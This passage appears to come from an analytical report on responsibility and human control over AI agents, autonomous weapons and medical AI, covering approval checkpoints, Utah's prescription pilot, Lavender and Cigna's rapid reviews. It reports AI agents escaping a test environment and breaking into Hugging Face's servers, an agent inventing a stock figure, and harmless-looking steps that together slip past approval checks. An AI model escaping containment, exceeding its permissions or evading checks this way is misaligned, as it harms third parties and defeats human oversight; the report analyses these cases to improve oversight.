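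Dayos, a business software company, sorts by consequence instead. It scored every type of internal IT request on how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it and whether human review was realistic. An agent handles about 60 per cent of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample of them biweekly. For another 30 per cent, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes. This is a better principle, but it depends on judging reversibility correctly. Dayos puts requests for access in the automatic group because it regards every action there as reversible, but someone given access by mistake may read information before the company withdraws it, and that cannot be undone.

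### Harmless steps that add up to harm

Danger can arise from a combination of steps, which approval checkpoints can miss because they are designed to catch particular dangerous steps. In the surname task, under CodeBuddy's default settings, the agent saves a backup in the project folder before changing the database. The engineer approves this because it is correctly described as leaving the original data unchanged. Next, the agent edits a settings file so that the website includes new help pages from the same folder, an edit covered by the session's earlier approval. Finally, it updates the site with a command that the engineer permanently approved last month. The backup goes online with the help pages, and anyone can download the customers' records.

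Each of these steps is sensible by itself. The engineer was asked only about the backup, and making one was good practice. Monitoring for suspicious commands might well miss the problem, because the final command is the usual one and only the folder's contents have changed. Stricter settings would make the agent ask before the update, but asking "publish the site?" would not help unless the request also listed the new files. A limit on the agent's data would work better, because an agent with access only to invented customer records could not publish real ones, whatever steps it took.

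Limits can fail in the same way if they apply to one action at a time. An agent that needs approval for payments above $1,000 can make thirty payments of $900 and spend $27,000 without approval. A limit on the total prevents this. In another of IMDA's cases, the data company Terminal 3 uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets a ceiling for the combined bank transfer, and the hardware blocks any action outside the director's authorisation. The director can make one decision for the whole chain of actions because a payroll has a predictable total.

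Checkpoints can also come too late to reveal the mistake. IMDA describes an agent that invents a stock figure early in a supply-chain task, which makes later orders far too large or too small. A manager may well have to approve the order, but the quantity in the request will follow correctly from the false figure, so the manager would have to check the stock independently to notice the error. IMDA recommends monitoring an agent's whole course of action for anomalies, sometimes with other agents. That might catch an order ten times the usual size, but probably not one that is 15 per cent too large.

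The agent that substituted one fly for the group would have passed all these controls. It had permission to use the data, did nothing irreversible and produced an unremarkable number, so somebody had to reconstruct what it had done. Dayos's audits serve a similar purpose by having a reviewer examine the agent's recorded reasoning for each sampled request. But IMDA cautions that an agent's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions, so an auditor also needs a log of the actions that is detailed enough to show which flies the agent counted.

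## Who is in control

A complete log can show what an agent did, but not who should have prevented it. Article 36 assumed in its proposals that a specific person, an "operator" or a "user", would receive the information, make the judgement and answer for the result. Armies can usually identify such a person. In hospitals, several people often could fill that role, and some medical software now works with no clinician at the point of decision. An AI agent may harm someone who has no connection to anyone who built or used the system.

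### Commanders and operators

Military law attaches responsibility to posts as well as acts, through a doctrine called command responsibility. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, applies it to crimes by forces under a commander's effective control. Commanders are criminally responsible if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them or bring the offenders to justice. This applies even if they did not order the crimes and were nowhere near them. A court can start by identifying who held the post, then examine what that person knew and did.

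The doctrine of command responsibility fits autonomous weapons poorly because it concerns crimes by subordinates, and a weapon has no intent and so cannot commit a crime. If an autonomous weapon hits a school and no soldier meant it to, there was no crime for the commander to prevent. A prosecutor would have to show that launching the weapon was itself criminal. The commander could then argue that nobody could have foreseen the strike, which is the excuse that creates the responsibility gap.

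Distance weakens a commander's control even when everyone in the chain of command is human. In 2018 appeal judges at the International Criminal Court acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader whose troops had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. One of their reasons was that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties a remote commander faces with troops in a foreign country. Bemba could communicate with his troops, but a commander who has launched a weapon that cannot be recalled has even fewer measures available.

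In 2026, the chair of the UN experts' group replaced "user" with "operator" in the revised draft, according to Acheson (2026) in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*. That account of the January consultation records no reason for the change. One possible advantage is that "operator" suggests an individual with a post and some training, while "user" can mean a state, a regiment or a soldier. But the operator of an autonomous weapon takes no part in choosing or attacking the target, and so may simply be whoever switched it on.

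By March the draft also referred to a "chain of human command and control" and stated that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed the principle but insisted that chains of command "will and must always be human", presumably because specifying "human" command could imply that another kind exists. The campaign added that accountability is only meaningful if people have meaningful control over the weapon. This qualification matters because a state could name an officer responsible for each weapon without giving that officer the means to understand or limit it.

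A human chain of command also leaves out many of the people who determine what the weapon does. A contractor's engineers may retrain the software that recognises targets long after the army has bought it. Even in the setting Article 36 wrote about, an officer could therefore be responsible for a weapon whose latest changes only the contractor understands. Acheson reports that some participants in the January consultation wanted every such modification to trigger new training and technical support, and that one delegation wanted oversight of development and supply chains. Others objected that the draft only recommended legal reviews, testing and training, when it should require them.

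### Clinician, hospital, manufacturer or patient

Suppose the image-reading software and the radiologist had both missed the nodule in the 62-year-old former smoker's lung. The radiologist is the obvious person to blame, because they signed the report and had full authority to disagree with the software. But the hospital chose the program, decided how many scans each radiologist should read and may have ignored complaints about both. The manufacturer knew which scanners had produced the training images. The patient consented to the scan, but she probably didn't know that software would help read it, and she could not have checked its work.

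It is also hard to find one person in charge at the manufacturer. *When Doctors and AI Interact* (Verdicchio and Perin, 2022) explains that programmers once wrote the rules medical software used to reach its conclusions. With machine learning, they instead supply data and adjust a complex mathematical function until it gives the right answers for cases they already know. They can measure how often the program errs on those cases, but they cannot follow what happens inside it. The manufacturer might therefore know that the program misses one nodule in twenty without being able to explain why it missed hers.

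Blaming the program achieves little. Verdicchio and Perin argue that moral agency requires self-awareness as well as autonomy, because an agent must be able to recognise an act as its own. Punishment is also meant to convey a message to the offender and to society, which it can't do if nobody regards the act as the machine's own. Authorities may suspend, reprogram or destroy a dangerous system, but only as a precaution. The duties remain with the people who designed, sold and used it.

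Verdicchio and Perin divide those duties using the "principle of confidence", a doctrine in European criminal law for people who work in teams. Each member may rely on the others to do their part properly unless there is a reason for doubt. A surgeon, for example, need not personally sterilise the instruments. In the case of the missed nodule, the radiologist could rely on the manufacturer's tests until the program began to miss things that a radiologist could see. The rule means clinicians do not have to answer for everything, but it works only if warnings reach them. If the hospital logs the errors and tells nobody, each radiologist may reasonably go on trusting the program.

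### Physicians who want the final word

Clinicians tend to claim control for themselves. In *Many roads lead to Rome*, Van Cauwenberge, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022) interviewed 24 physicians at Ghent University Hospital, which was preparing to adopt electronic records with built-in decision support. The physicians thought aloud while sorting thirty statements about what a hypothetical system might do in four clinical situations, including prescribing a drug and ordering a scan. They were glad to let the system handle paperwork and organise data, and many welcomed reminders of rare illnesses.

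Almost all the physicians in the study by Van Cauwenberge and colleagues thought that final responsibility should stay with a human physician. Some gave no objective reason and just wanted to be in control. One said, "I always want to do what I want." Others thought that a physician must always know what is going on, or appealed to their professional autonomy. The perception of control mattered more than actual control. Van Cauwenberge and colleagues concluded that physicians regard themselves as finally responsible only if they perceive that they are in charge, have a general idea of what the system is suggesting, and can overrule it at any time.

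Van Cauwenberge and colleagues concluded that their respondents really wanted "a very limited version of control". Several physicians preferred a system that would let them override a suggestion only if they gave a reason, because this might stop careless colleagues. The Lithuanian bioethicists' ban on forced automation would rule out this design wherever accepting a suggestion requires no reason.

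They interpret the wish for final responsibility partly as a reaction to the threat of automation. Physicians saw diagnosis and treatment as the core of their work, and final responsibility as perhaps the main difference between a human physician and an electronic one. One feared becoming "a robot who needs to press on some buttons", which is almost exactly the position of the person in Asaro's example who presses "fire" when a light comes on.

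The study is small, covers one hospital, and concerns software that few of the physicians had used, so it can't show how they would behave with a real system. But it is a good reason not to judge human control by asking clinicians whether they feel in control, because an override button could satisfy them even if they were unable to judge when to press it.

### Moral crumple zones

A physician who accepts final responsibility without much control is in the dangerous position that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human in a highly automated system can similarly protect the technology's reputation by absorbing the moral and legal blame when the whole system fails, despite having had limited control over it.

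One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. An indicator light on the control panel showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They believed that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

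"Operator error" is an accurate description of the accident, but it leaves out most of the people who could have prevented it. The operators made the mistake that turned a fault into a serious accident, and the presidential commission that investigated blamed them for it. But the commission also found poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room. A valve of the same kind had stuck open at another plant 18 months earlier, and the manufacturer had not passed on a clear warning.

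A moral crumple zone is almost the opposite of a responsibility gap, because someone is held responsible for the harm, but unfairly. Both can arise from the same accident, because an institution that can't find a properly responsible person may blame whoever was closest. Requiring a "human in the loop" can make this easier by guaranteeing that someone is nearby. The concept doesn't excuse every operator, though. For example, a radiologist who had the time and training to find a clearly visible nodule but didn't look is at fault.

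### Eye screening without an eye doctor

One way to avoid blaming a clinician unfairly is to take the clinician out of the decision and make somebody else liable for it. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that screens adults with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, which damages the retina and can lead to blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes with a specified camera, and the program analyses the images without a clinician having to interpret them. If it detects more than mild disease, it advises referral to an eye specialist. Otherwise it advises another test in 12 months. It gives no result if the photographs are too poor.

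The evidence came from a trial of 900 people at ten primary care sites, reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). The program detected 87 per cent of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91 per cent of those without it. Someone had to take responsibility for the patients it missed, about one in eight of those with more than mild disease.

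The maker accepted that liability and took out malpractice insurance. Its founder, the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, and his co-authors Tobey and Char argued in *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* (2020) that the maker of an autonomous system should be liable for harm from its diagnostic output, provided the clinic uses it properly and for its authorised purpose. They thought it wrong to make clinicians fully liable for a judgement those clinicians would not be comfortable making themselves. The American Medical Association had adopted a similar policy in 2019, under which the developers of autonomous clinical AI must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses.

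This division of duties reflects what each party can do. A family doctor usually can't read a retinal photograph well enough to catch the program's errors, but the clinic can choose suitable patients, take good photographs and make sure anyone with a positive result sees a specialist. If the clinic forgets the referral, the maker's promise does not cover the resulting harm. The maker can make this promise partly because the program is used to answer one narrow question from one kind of image, and a large trial has measured how often it is wrong.

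The company later renamed itself Digital Diagnostics and the product LumineticsCore. Other makers' autonomous screening programs have since won FDA authorisation, and in 2021 the United States gained a billing code for such eye examinations. The arrangement now extends beyond its first product, but it is still a model for tasks with clear limits, not for medical judgement in general.

### Utah's prescription trial

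Since January 2026, Utah residents have been able to renew some prescriptions through Doctronic, an AI service, for $4. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The system checks a national prescription database, asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health, and decides whether to renew. It covers about 190 medicines, including drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and asthma. The system is not allowed to start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew a controlled substance.

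A state office that can waive rules for companies testing AI made the trial possible. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which runs for 12 months and reduces the role of physicians in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
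2. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews every renewal afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

In the last phase, if the system handled 1,000 renewals a month, at least 900 would get no physician review unless the system flagged them or the pharmacist or patient asked for one. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives a different threshold for the first two phases, based on the number of requests in each group of medicines instead of the number of patients. That threshold would keep physicians involved for longer.

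In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board called for a suspension of the trial. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a licensed physician was still reviewing every decision. That was a fair answer for the time being, but the trial was designed to phase out that review. The board could only advise. According to Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, it had learned of the programme from news reports, and the five-member body overseeing the programme in July consisted of AI specialists, none of them doctors. Physicians were still reviewing all the renewals that month, but the company expected to automate them soon.

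Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to figures from the local broadcaster KUER cited in Nonalgorithmic. The company reports 97 per cent agreement with human doctors and no adverse events. The state has asked ten volunteer clinicians to check the results. In 13 of the renewals under review, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI and there were safety concerns. Without the total number of renewals reviewed, this count cannot confirm or refute the company's agreement rate.

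Utah is expanding its experiments. In October it announced pilots in areas such as acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, along with outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). The evaluators are an improvement on the Doctronic trial, which Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* had criticised for having no plans for an independent evaluation after deployment.

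### Who answers for a wrong renewal in Utah

The agreement makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service, preserves the legal remedies of anyone harmed, and requires the company to cover any claims against the state agencies involved. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. The health law scholar Michelle Mello notes there that courts have not yet decided who is liable in such cases, mostly because nobody has brought one. She considers most of the medicines low-risk.

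However, the terms that patients accept deny any physician–patient relationship, cap damages and require individual arbitration, according to a JAMA Internal Medicine article summarised by Nonalgorithmic. The state also exempted the AI service from the usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. Doctronic promises to log every decision point for review, so the company could probably work out how a bad renewal happened more easily than the patient could.

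With an ordinary renewal, a patient can complain about a named clinician who has a licence, a board and an insurer. The researchers count five parties to an automated renewal: the developer, the patient, who agreed to the terms, the pharmacy, the state agency and a contracted physician who reviewed earlier requests. The consumer group Public Citizen objects that clinicians remain professionally liable while AI companies try to avoid equivalent liability. In its May *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), the group asked the state to require clear physician accountability for every act that counts as practising medicine.

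The patient's role is also new. The eye-screening program works from a photograph, but Doctronic relies heavily on what patients report. Some medicines on its list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, need regular blood tests. The system is supposed to ask whether the patient has had them, but public materials don't show that it has access to the results. As the JAMA researchers put it, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." A patient who truthfully reports having had the test may not know that the result was abnormal, so the service in effect depends on someone who lacks the training to know which facts matter.

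### Developers, deployers, users and third parties

Agents also affect people who never agreed to deal with them. In the earlier example of the coding agent that accidentally put a customer database online, the developer is the company that trained the underlying model, the deployer is the company with the faulty sign-up form, and the user is the engineer who gave the agent the task. The customers are affected third parties. They are more like civilians near a military target than like patients, because they have no chance to ask questions and cannot stop the agent.

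Each of these parties could have prevented a different part of the accident. The developer influences how carefully the model behaves in every deployment but has never seen this company's folders. The deployer decides whether an agent may handle real customer records. The engineer sees the approval requests but may not know what the agent did between them. The customers can only discover the harm afterwards.

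Singapore's framework places the main responsibility on deployers, which "remain accountable" for what their agents do. IMDA recognises that deployers depend on other suppliers, including model developers, the platforms that host the models, toolmakers and the providers who combine models and tools into an agent. One organisation can hold several of these roles. A deployer should use contracts to settle who is responsible for security, performance and data protection. If a supplier won't disclose how its agent handles data, or can't provide logs, the deployer should consider another product or give the agent less to do.

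IMDA suggests that, within an organization deploying agents, leaders decide what the agents may be used for and which data they may access. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents, while cybersecurity teams set minimum protections and attack the system to find weaknesses. Users must follow the rules, attend training and report problems.

Each agent should also have a unique identity tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and should not have wider permissions than the human who authorised it. Tying one agent to another shows who is in charge only if someone can follow the links back to a person. IMDA's diagram of the chain ends with the user and does not include affected third parties.

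The professional services firm PwC Singapore gave an example of how an organisation can divide duties. Its system uses three agents to research and draft sections of internal reports, and four groups are responsible for different parts of the work.

| Group | What it answers for |
|---|---|
| Use case owner | Whether the firm should use the system for this purpose at all, whether it does so responsibly, and whether human oversight is adequate |
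| Technology Risk Management Team | Assessing security and compliance risks, and advising on access and controls |
| AI Factory, the team that built the system | Design, safeguards, and watching for changes in the underlying model |
| Users and subject specialists | Checking each draft for accuracy and completeness before anyone relies on it |

Suppose an update to the underlying model makes the system misread a tax rule. AI Factory should notice that the model has changed, and the specialist should notice the error in the draft. If the specialist lacked the knowledge to catch it, the use case owner has to explain why that person was reviewing the draft. The owner's role is the most valuable part of the scheme because the owner is responsible for whether the oversight is adequate, not just for one step in it. This is an easy case, though, because the agents produce a first draft for expert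 colleagues, and nothing happens until a human uses it.

### Claims against the developer

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, which he calls a public nuisance under state law (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them.

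OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user in this case, and Hugging Face was the third party, so it is unusually easy to identify the responsible organisation, though not a responsible individual. Bonta's argument does not seem to require showing that an employee chose the target, because it concerns what the company knew and how it built and tested its models. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". This directly answers the excuse that opens a responsibility gap, which is that the harm could not have been foreseen. A developer that knows its agents sometimes escape their limits may have to answer for an escape even if it could not have predicted where they would go.

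OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The first argument also works against OpenAI, because a problem known to the whole industry is easier to foresee. Still, the suit's claims are allegations, and a court may be reluctant to extend public nuisance this far, even though it is a broad legal category.

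The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would make developers explicitly liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Third parties would benefit most, since they have no contract with any of the companies involved and may not be able to tell which company's settings caused the harm. The bill would also put government evaluators inside AI companies.

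It makes sense to start with developers because they know the most about how a model fails, can correct it for every customer at once, and can spread the cost of accidents through prices or insurance. But in the database example, the deployer gave the agent real customer records, and the engineer permanently approved the command that published them. If the developer paid for everything, the deployer and the engineer would have less reason to be careful. Courts would also have to decide whose intentions determine whether an action was "unintended", since the engineer intended each step they approved.

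### Whether dividing duties closes the gap

The best argument for dividing duties is that people can then be blamed for neglecting a task they knew was theirs, such as testing a model after an update or checking that patients with positive results see a specialist. This is much fairer than blaming them for a particular harm they couldn't foresee. If every important task has an owner, most failures will involve somebody who did not do their part. Duties can also match people's abilities, so that the family doctor doesn't answer for a retinal diagnosis and the software maker doesn't answer for a lost referral.

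The opposing argument starts with what political theorists call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them seems responsible for it. Dividing duties can make this worse, because everyone may do their part and the harm may still happen. For example, the Utah patient may have had her thyroid test without learning that the result was abnormal. She answers every question honestly, the system follows its guidelines, the monthly sample doesn't include her renewal, the pharmacist sees nothing unusual, and the state receives its report on time. The test result would have protected her, but it was in a laboratory's files and nobody was assigned to connect it to the renewal.

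Tracing fails here because no one person both understood the system and accepted responsibility for it. It failed for the same reason with the weapon, which the programmers understood and the commanders accepted responsibility for. The patient also has to work out which of five parties failed her before she can complain. She has no right to a record from the service, and she may have only an arbitrator to hear her claim.

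This objection is strong against schemes that only assign separate tasks, but weaker if someone must also check that the tasks fit together and answer for problems that no single task covers. PwC's use case owner comes close to this role, as does the maker of the eye-screening program within the limits of its promise. It is fair to hold such a person responsible even for a harm that nobody predicted, because their job was to look for missing connections between tasks. In Utah, that would mean asking before launch which medicines depend on test results that the system can't see, and taking those off the list.

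Someone who answers for the whole system must also have the power to change it, or the role becomes another moral crumple zone. A company can meet this requirement more easily than an individual employee can. A payment from the company's insurer may be enough after a wrong prescription, but it is not enough after an unlawful killing, because it does not provide a person who understood the risk and accepts the blame.

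Utah's arrangement matches responsibility to power only in part. Doctronic designs the questions, decides when to call a physician and keeps the logs. Its agreement with the state holds it fully responsible for all of this. But Doctronic's terms of service limit what it owes patients, who control almost nothing except their own answers.

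## Whether there is time to think

A person can be responsible for a system and able to stop it, yet have no time to decide whether to do so. In 2012, a year before Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control", the philosopher Peter Asaro wrote that whoever verifies a target and initiates lethal force must have "sufficient time to be deliberative", as well as training and good information. Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) opens with this passage.

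People may lack time to think because events move quickly, as when a missile is approaching or an artery has burst, or because an organisation gives its reviewers more cases than they can consider. In the second situation, the organisation could create time by hiring more people or taking on fewer cases, so a lack of time is a much weaker excuse.

### Missile defence and planned strikes

Some weapons have never given their operators much time to think. Suppose a ship's radar first detects a missile 15 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound. The missile will arrive in 50 seconds. In that time the crew must establish that it is hostile and intercept it at a safe distance from the ship. That may leave an operator a few seconds to decide, or less if several missiles arrive together.

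Defensive systems can fire without approval for each shot because an incoming missile leaves too little time to deliberate. An operator can still abort, but a commander has time to think carefully only before any missile appears, when deciding whether to switch on the automatic mode. A good result depends on the commander correctly forecasting what will come into range, which may include friendly aircraft.

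For a planned air strike, by contrast, NATO may study a target for months before anyone assigns it to a pilot, so the assumption that people have time to deliberate fitted these strikes well. But they had this time partly because analysts found targets slowly, which limited how many headquarters staff could approve. Software that proposes targets removes this limit, so each proposal gets less attention unless the number of reviewers grows as fast as the number of proposals.

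### Twenty seconds for a suggested target

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described such a system in +972 Magazine, an Israeli–Palestinian outlet, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. The Israeli army had used the system, called Lavender, to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Abraham interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers. One said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each suggested target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man.

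The army replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and the army's own directives.

These accounts can both be true, because the army described what its rules require and the officer described what he did. Other people may also have examined the intelligence earlier, so a target may have received more than 20 seconds of thought in total. But if this officer was supposed to judge whether the army could lawfully attack a particular person, 20 seconds was too short to read the evidence behind the suggestion, let alone question it. The pace seems to have come from the number of people the system had marked, since there was apparently no emergency comparable to an approaching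 missile.

Rules on autonomous weapons may not cover a system like Lavender. The US Department of Defense and the UN experts both define autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. Lavender only suggested targets. An officer approved them and someone else carried out the attack, so there was human intervention under these definitions, whether it took an hour or 20 seconds.

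A military could therefore choose targets at close to machine speed and avoid every measure in the UN experts' draft, as long as someone confirms each target. The law of war would still apply, including the duty to take precautions. But if the special rules apply only when there is no human step, a military has a reason to keep that step but no reason to give the person more time.

### Medical software for urgent decisions

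American medical regulators treat a lack of time in the opposite way. Decision support software is exempt from device regulation only if clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, software intended for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet this condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time for the review. The FDA therefore still regulates it as a medical device.

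The agency bases this on automation bias, which it thinks is stronger in urgent situations, where the clinician cannot adequately consider other information. Several of its examples pair two similar programs, only one of which is for urgent use.

| FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements | FDA keeps the program under oversight |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours |
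| Recommends a course of care for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near-real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |

The FDA regulates medical software when clinicians are likely to approve its output in a hurry, whereas a hurried approval can keep weapons software out of the regulated category. The FDA's approach is sensible when decisions can't be delayed. It doesn't give the clinician more time, but it moves some of the scrutiny to an earlier stage, when the agency can examine the maker's evidence without a patient waiting.

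The FDA's limit on time-critical software is less helpful when the time pressure comes from the workplace. A doctor might use the program for chronic back pain in a ten-minute appointment, with forty unread alerts on the screen. The FDA assesses the use that the maker intends, and in one of its examples of exempt software it expects the clinician to have enough time. The limit is also unclear. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), notes that the agency moved it from one legal condition to another but still did not explain which decisions count as time-critical. A warning about the next 24 hours, for example, may well leave a doctor time to read how the program reached it.

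### An insurer's 1.2 seconds per claim

The best-known case of hurried medical review involved no urgency. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, rejected certain claims. In many states a company doctor must review a claim before an insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. Cigna's system, known as PXDX for "procedure to diagnosis", compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay, and sent the mismatches to the company's doctors.

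Over two months in 2022, those doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents. That is about 100 hours in total. Former employees said that the doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

The patients had already been treated, so a doctor could have spent half an hour on a claim without harming anyone medically. The reviews were fast because of cost. Having a nurse and a doctor look at a claim before refusing it could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying small bills had been cheaper. Signing refusals in bulk made it worthwhile to refuse small bills too. When Cigna considered adding one nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated that it would refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. It expected only 5 per cent of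 people to appeal against a PXDX refusal.

Cigna Healthcare (2023) answered in July that PXDX was simple software that matched codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". Cigna used it for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically paid the vast majority of the claims that went through it. Refusals made up less than 1 per cent of the company's claims. The process took place after treatment, so it denied nobody care, and doctors in Cigna's network were not supposed to bill patients for the refused amount. Cigna had earlier told the reporters that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but its July statement gave no other figure for the time they spent.

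Most of this answer is about how much harm the process did, and it leaves open whether a doctor exercised any judgement. A better defence would be that no judgement was needed, because if a test is justified only for certain diagnoses, comparing two codes is enough to decide the claim. But then the signature on the refusal letter misleads the patient, who will assume that a doctor considered the claim.

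The rule also produced mistakes that someone reading the file could have corrected. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay for it. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although doctors need a test to document a deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the medical record and found the test justified.

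The courts have not settled whether such reviews are lawful. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of a proposed class action over the refusals go ahead. The judge dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for denied benefits but allowed them to amend those claims (*Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, Bloomberg Government, 2025). In August 2026 the two sides were still asking for more time to prepare the case (*Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp Joint Stipulation*, 2026).

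### When waiting would harm the patient

In surgery, time to think can be bad for the patient. Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues set out this problem in their work on surgical robots. How much time a surgeon needs for meaningful control depends on what the robot does:

- If the robot corrects the surgeon's hand movements, the surgeon needs time to notice an unwanted correction and override it.
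- If it performs a task under supervision, the surgeon must check more often when the tissue is hard to predict. Intestines shift with breathing and blood flow, whereas bone stays where it is.
- If it proposes several strategies, the surgeon must understand the reasons for each and compare them before choosing.

Ficuciello and colleagues then weaken the requirement in two steps. First, if a robot plans and acts faster than a person, it could start its chosen strategy by default, leaving the surgeon a short time to veto it. Second, in some emergencies the surgeon might not even have a veto. When an aneurysm, a weakened and bulging artery, bleeds severely, a robot might stabilise the patient before a surgeon could approve the plan. They call this "restricted unconditional autonomy", in which the robot would choose and carry out a strategy without human permission, but only for a limited part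 of the operation.

The proposal was speculative, and no robot had that kind of autonomy when they made it in 2019. Ficuciello, Hamedani and Tamburrini (2024), in *Meaningful human control of increasingly autonomous robots for surgery*, still describe emergency surgery as a case where human control and the patient's good may conflict. The argument depends on the premise that the delay would do more harm than the surgeon's judgement would prevent. Comparing robots with surgeons on the same task could test this. If the premise is true, insisting on approval is hard to defend because, as Hille and colleagues point out, failing to act in medicine often has severe consequences for the patient.

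A brief veto may be the worst option, even though it looks like a cautious compromise. A surgeon who has four seconds to object can't assess the robot's plan, yet will seem to have accepted it. This puts the surgeon in a moral crumple zone, where they could be blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. If the hospital instead gave the robot full authority over one task, it would at least be clear that the decision was made earlier, by whoever judged the robot good enough.

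### How many people it takes to review agents' requests

AI agents can make people the slowest part of almost any office task. IMDA describes a system of agents from the Singaporean company Cyber Sierra that fills in security questionnaires for a large financial institution in Hong Kong. The system cut the time needed from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. Such questionnaires usually contain hundreds of questions, and checking 300 answers at one minute each would take a person five hours, 20 times as long as the agents took. Even with that check, the institution would save a lot of time, but a manager who wants the full saving will be tempted to shorten it.

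The problem grows with the number of agents. If they need permission for some of their actions, the number of people who must be reviewing at any moment is:

reviewers = agents running × requests per agent per hour × hours per review

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, gives an idea of the scale. About 10,000 agents found the company's proof in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Suppose that people had needed to approve some of the agents' steps, that every agent ran continuously for the 88 hours and made one request an hour, and that each review took one minute. None of these assumptions is a reported fact.

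The agents would then have made 880,000 requests, which would have taken about 14,700 hours to review. OpenAI would have needed about 167 people working nonstop, or about 500 working eight-hour shifts. The hours and the number of reviewers change in proportion to the time each review takes.

| Time per request | Total review time | People reviewing at any moment, rounded up |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 73,300 hours | 834 |
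| 1 minute | 14,700 hours | 167 |
| 20 seconds | 4,900 hours | 56 |
| 1.2 seconds | 290 hours | 4 |

At the average speed of Cigna's doctors, four people could have approved every request, and the company could truthfully have said that a human had authorised each one. Five people who spend a minute on each request can handle 300 an hour, so each of the 10,000 agents could ask only once every 33 hours, or two or three times in the whole run. Approval checkpoints on this scale have to be very rare if people are to think about each request.

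This may not matter much for a mathematical proof, because a computer can check the finished result line by line. Most work has no such test, and even a correct result does not show what the agents did to reach it.

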